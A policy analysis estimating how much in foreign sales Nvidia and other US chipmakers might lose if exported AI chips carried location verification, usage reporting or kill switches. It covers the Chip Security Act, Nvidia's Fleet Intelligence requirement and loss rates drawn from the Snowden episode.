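Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the sales that governance features would cost American chipmakers. Applying loss rates from the Snowden episode to Nvidia's data-centre sales outside the United States and China gives a range of $0.2 billion to $18 billion a year. A public check on a chip's location would probably cost under $5 billion in sales, and Nvidia might lose nothing while it has more orders than it can fill. A remote off switch could cost much more, but the Snowden episode gives no good way to measure that.

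### The features and the Chip Security Act

Location verification can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Mainland China's data centres are well over 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key and answering from another machine.

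The server can tell roughly where the chip is but gets no information about the work it is doing. Usage reporting would reveal more to an outsider, such as how busy the chips are or what kind of job they are running. Remote disabling is the kill switch that Nvidia says its chips do not have. A bank in Frankfurt might not mind the US government knowing where its chips are, but it would care a great deal if the government could turn them off.

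Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which is quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to check whether smugglers have diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. One option is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and location signals as others.

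Commerce could therefore satisfy this text with inspectors and paperwork and leave the chips unchanged. It could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relied on a release from the bill's supporters, said that the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) more accurately described it as light regulation that does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0.

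Other provisions could matter more to a foreign buyer. Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, and Commerce could keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Commerce would also have two years to study "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so a company choosing chips in 2027 could not know what functions their replacements would have in 2030.

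The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval it needed from the lawmakers negotiating that bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. If the bill passes in December, Commerce's one-year deadline falls at the end of 2027.

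### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, for tracking its GPUs, the processors that run most AI work. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program is open source and can read data from the chips but not change anything. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the service is free and that Nvidia had earlier shown it could estimate which country a chip was in from the time it took to communicate with the company's servers.

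Nvidia's monitoring tool combines location verification with usage reporting. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists how busy each GPU is, how much data moves through its memory, and its power use and temperature, which help an operator find idle or overheating machines. The tool cannot disable a chip, and Nvidia says its GPUs contain no physical tracker.

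At first customers could decline to use it, and Jacobs thought this made the tool nearly useless against smuggling. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, which would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them (Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

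Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or penalty either. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, worth about $4 billion at an assumed $40,000 each. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter. Most foreign buyers have therefore not yet had to decide whether they object to the requirement.

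### The arguments over lost and gained sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection has not held up well. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced a tracking requirement of its own.

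Even a feature that works perfectly could drive buyers away. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, says that the association and other opponents fear the Act would reduce chip exports. A foreign buyer can't easily confirm that a location check does nothing else, and may expect the next Congress to ask for more. A rival can advertise that its chips have no such function. A foreign government that already favours domestic chips can cite the American law as a reason to exclude Nvidia's.

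Nvidia has made this case most forcefully about kill switches. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's position that Washington should not require them. Fifteen months later, the company was willing to require location reporting, which suggests that it sees the two features very differently. It was under heavy pressure by then, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress. But if Nvidia had expected foreign cloud companies to leave in large numbers, it could have offered more inspections instead of location reporting.

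Researchers at two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), have argued that open, limited features could keep exports legal. The US government blocks some sales to countries such as Malaysia because it can't tell whether the chips will stay there. If a seller can prove that the chips it shipped earlier stayed, officials have less reason to block the next shipment. The features have to be open so that buyers can check what they do, and limited so that buyers have little to object to.

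GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that more reliable verification would raise sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets. They develop location technology and acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit. Sputnik reported that they gave several ways sales could grow, but its summary includes no estimate of how much.

This argument depends on whether Washington would allow more exports in return. None of the provisions that Rehman quotes would oblige it to. It would almost certainly not do so for China, because another measure in the same defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, whatever features they carry. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports both measures, wants to stop chip sales to China and thinks that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

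Southeast Asia is a better test. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as American controls tightened. If location checks led Washington and Nvidia to let those shipments resume, the sales would count as a benefit of the feature.

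Location checks might not be enough, though. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its owner rents it first to an approved customer and then to someone else. A location check would return the same result both times. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns who uses the chips, so officials may want usage reporting or customer checks before they relax restrictions. Foreign buyers would find those harder to accept than location checks.

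### A worked estimate

The net sales penalty is the revenue from buyers who might object, times the share of that revenue lost because of the feature, minus the sales the feature makes possible.

Nvidia does not publish data-centre revenue by region, but its quarterly and annual filings break down total revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters. In the four quarters to July 2026, customers based outside the United States and China bought $69.6 billion of its products, or 23 percent of the total. In the quarter to October 2026, data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If 23 percent of that came from outside the United States and China, those sales were worth about $25 billion that quarter, or roughly $100 billion a year.

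The $100 billion base is rough because the share it relies on varies. That share was 16 percent in the quarter to April 2026 and 29 percent in the next quarter, which would put the base between $70 billion and $126 billion.

The larger problem is that customers based in Taiwan account for 93 percent of the $69.6 billion, and many of them are probably manufacturers that build servers for companies elsewhere, including American cloud providers. If three quarters of the Taiwanese purchases went to American customers, the revenue from foreign buyers would be only about $30 billion a year. In the other direction, chips that Microsoft buys for a data centre in Ireland count as American revenue. Its Irish customers might distrust those chips, even though Microsoft is unlikely to.

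The table applies rates from the Snowden episode to the $100 billion. The lowest rate is Forrester's $0.5 billion divided by ITIF's three-year foreign cloud market of $274.6 billion, and the 8 and 13 percent rates are ITIF's low and high totals divided by the same market. The 3 to 5 percent is Staten's more moderate estimate from 2013, and the 18 percent is the fall in Cisco's orders from China that autumn. The last two columns subtract invented amounts for sales that the feature makes possible. The larger amount, $10 billion, is about the value of Nvidia's licensed sales to China at their October 2026 rate.

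| Rate | Sales lost per year | Net result if the feature makes $5bn of sales possible | Net result if it makes $10bn possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (Forrester, 2015) | $0.2bn | gain of $4.8bn | gain of $9.8bn |
| 3–5% (Staten, 2013) | $3–5bn | gain of up to $2bn | gain of $5–7bn |
| 8% (ITIF, low case) | $8bn | loss of $3bn | gain of $2bn |
| 13% (ITIF, high case) | $13bn | loss of $8bn | loss of $3bn |
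| 18% (Cisco in China) | $18bn | loss of $13bn | loss of $8bn |

On this base, each percentage point of lost sales costs $1 billion a year. If foreign buyers account for only $30 billion of annual sales, every figure in the second column falls by 70 percent, and the extreme case costs $5.4 billion.

The rates are illustrations, because they measure different things. ITIF's percentages are shares of the whole foreign cloud market. They would be 10 and 16 percent as shares of American firms' expected sales, which are closer to what Nvidia's revenue measures. Forrester's rate may use a narrower definition of cloud services, and Cisco's covers one quarter's orders in one country. Cloud customers also pay continuously and can stop, whereas a buyer who already owns Nvidia's chips can only decline to buy more.

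The middle of the range is easier to defend than the ends, because Forrester's dollar figure looks too low given its own survey results, and ITIF's totals were probably too high by at least a factor of two. If foreign buyers react to a location check as they did to the NSA disclosures, the sales penalty would be roughly 2 to 5 percent, or $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

Some sales would be lost because the feature stops smuggling, not because buyers distrust it. In a case filed in March 2026, American prosecutors alleged that one intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that smugglers sent some $510 million of that equipment to China within a few weeks. If location checks work, buyers like that one will stop ordering. The alleged purchases averaged $1.25 billion a year, more than 1 percent of the $100 billion base, though part of the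 price of a server goes to companies other than Nvidia. A chipmaker might report these lost sales as a cost of the feature, but preventing them is the purpose of the law.

### How far the Snowden comparison holds

The loss rates come from the Snowden episode, which differed from a chip mandate in several ways. Some of these differences suggest a larger sales penalty for chips and others a smaller one.

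**The feature would be public.** The NSA's secrecy spread suspicion to every American company. With a published law and an open-source program, buyers could find out what the feature does and plan for it, rather than learn of it from a leaked photograph. This should lower the penalty, at least among companies that mainly worry about surprises.

Publicity can also hurt sales. A government that wants to exclude American chips no longer needs to prove that they contain governance features, because Congress will have said that they do. China's regulator summoned Nvidia when such features had only been proposed. Buyers may also suspect that a public feature hides a secret one. The open-source code would not rule this out, because it covers the program on the customer's server but not the chip's firmware. The Clipper Chip was also a public feature, but there are no sales figures to learn from because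 the White House backed down.

**A governance feature would reveal less about buyers than PRISM did, unless it also reports usage.** PRISM gave the US government the content of foreigners' emails. A location check gives it the rough position of a piece of equipment, which many customers already disclose to their suppliers. A buyer country's government may even want more disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its GPUs. He wanted to prevent illegal re-exports and was not asking for trackers, but German officials made no similar request of American technology companies in 2013.

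Usage reporting is closer to what alarmed foreign customers after the Snowden disclosures. Fleet Intelligence sends operating data to a service run by an American company. A European cloud provider might reasonably ask whether a US agency could obtain that data without telling the provider, just as Staten's hypothetical French clients worried about data held by American providers.

**A kill switch would create a new fear.** Foreign customers who cancelled orders over the NSA's router implants were worried about spying rather than about the NSA turning off their networks. If Washington could disable chips remotely, a hospital or ministry would depend on its goodwill for as long as it used them. The rates in the table can't account for that fear. The nearest evidence is China's response to Washington's changing rules on the H20. A ministry that hesitates to buy chips because Washington might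 stop selling them would hesitate more if Washington could also disable the chips the ministry already owned.

Governments would probably react most strongly. Germany's government dropped Verizon, and China's procurement office barred Windows 8. Nvidia now sells to "sovereign customers", its term for governments that want their own AI computing. The sales penalty could therefore be large among governments even if it is small overall.

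**Buyers have fewer substitutes.** A Chilean bank that distrusted Cisco in 2013 could buy from a Finnish or Chinese company. An AI company can't avoid location verification by switching from Nvidia to AMD, because the Act would cover both. The Snowden episode suggests this matters a great deal, since American firms lost little in Chinese markets where no domestic product could replace theirs. But a mandate that lasts for years gives foreign chipmakers more reason to build an alternative, so the penalty could start small and grow.

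**Chips are scarce.** In November 2025 Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia (2025)), and Nvidia forecasts that demand will exceed supply until at least January 2028, so it could resell most chips that foreign buyers turned down. Even the $18 billion loss in the table is only 4 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which is running at about $430 billion a year, so Nvidia would still sell every chip if orders exceeded supply by 5 percent.

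The timing weakens this argument. Commerce would have until December 2027 to require a mechanism, a month before the earliest date Nvidia expects supply to catch up with demand. The mandate could therefore begin to affect foreign buyers just as Nvidia starts to need them again. Nvidia has also committed to spend $390 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in its next financial year. If foreign orders fell after the shortage ended, it might have to write off stock, as it did with the H20.

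Cisco was still selling in China when the Snowden disclosures came, but Nvidia has already ended its licensed sales there, so a location check would put few sales at risk. The estimate therefore mostly leaves out the Chinese reaction, which was the strongest in the Snowden episode.

Nvidia could still lose one kind of Chinese revenue. It earned $7.9 billion from companies based in China and Hong Kong in the quarter to July 2026, mostly from sales other than licensed chips. That is a rate of about $32 billion a year, more than the largest loss in the table. If much of that spending is for data centres in places like Malaysia, those customers have an obvious reason to avoid hardware that reports its location and use to Americans. But the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November may already block many of these sales, and those losses couldn't be blamed on a location feature.

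Nvidia's new requirement could soon provide better evidence than any of these comparisons. It applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to American ones, so the two groups' purchases could be compared before and after November 2026, a kind of comparison that nobody made for cloud providers in 2013. But Nvidia combines both groups in a category that also includes industrial companies and other businesses, with $47.5 billion of sales in the October quarter. The remote-access rule also took effect eleven days before Nvidia's announcement and, like the requirement, falls mainly on foreign data centres, so either the rule or the requirement could explain a drop in their orders.
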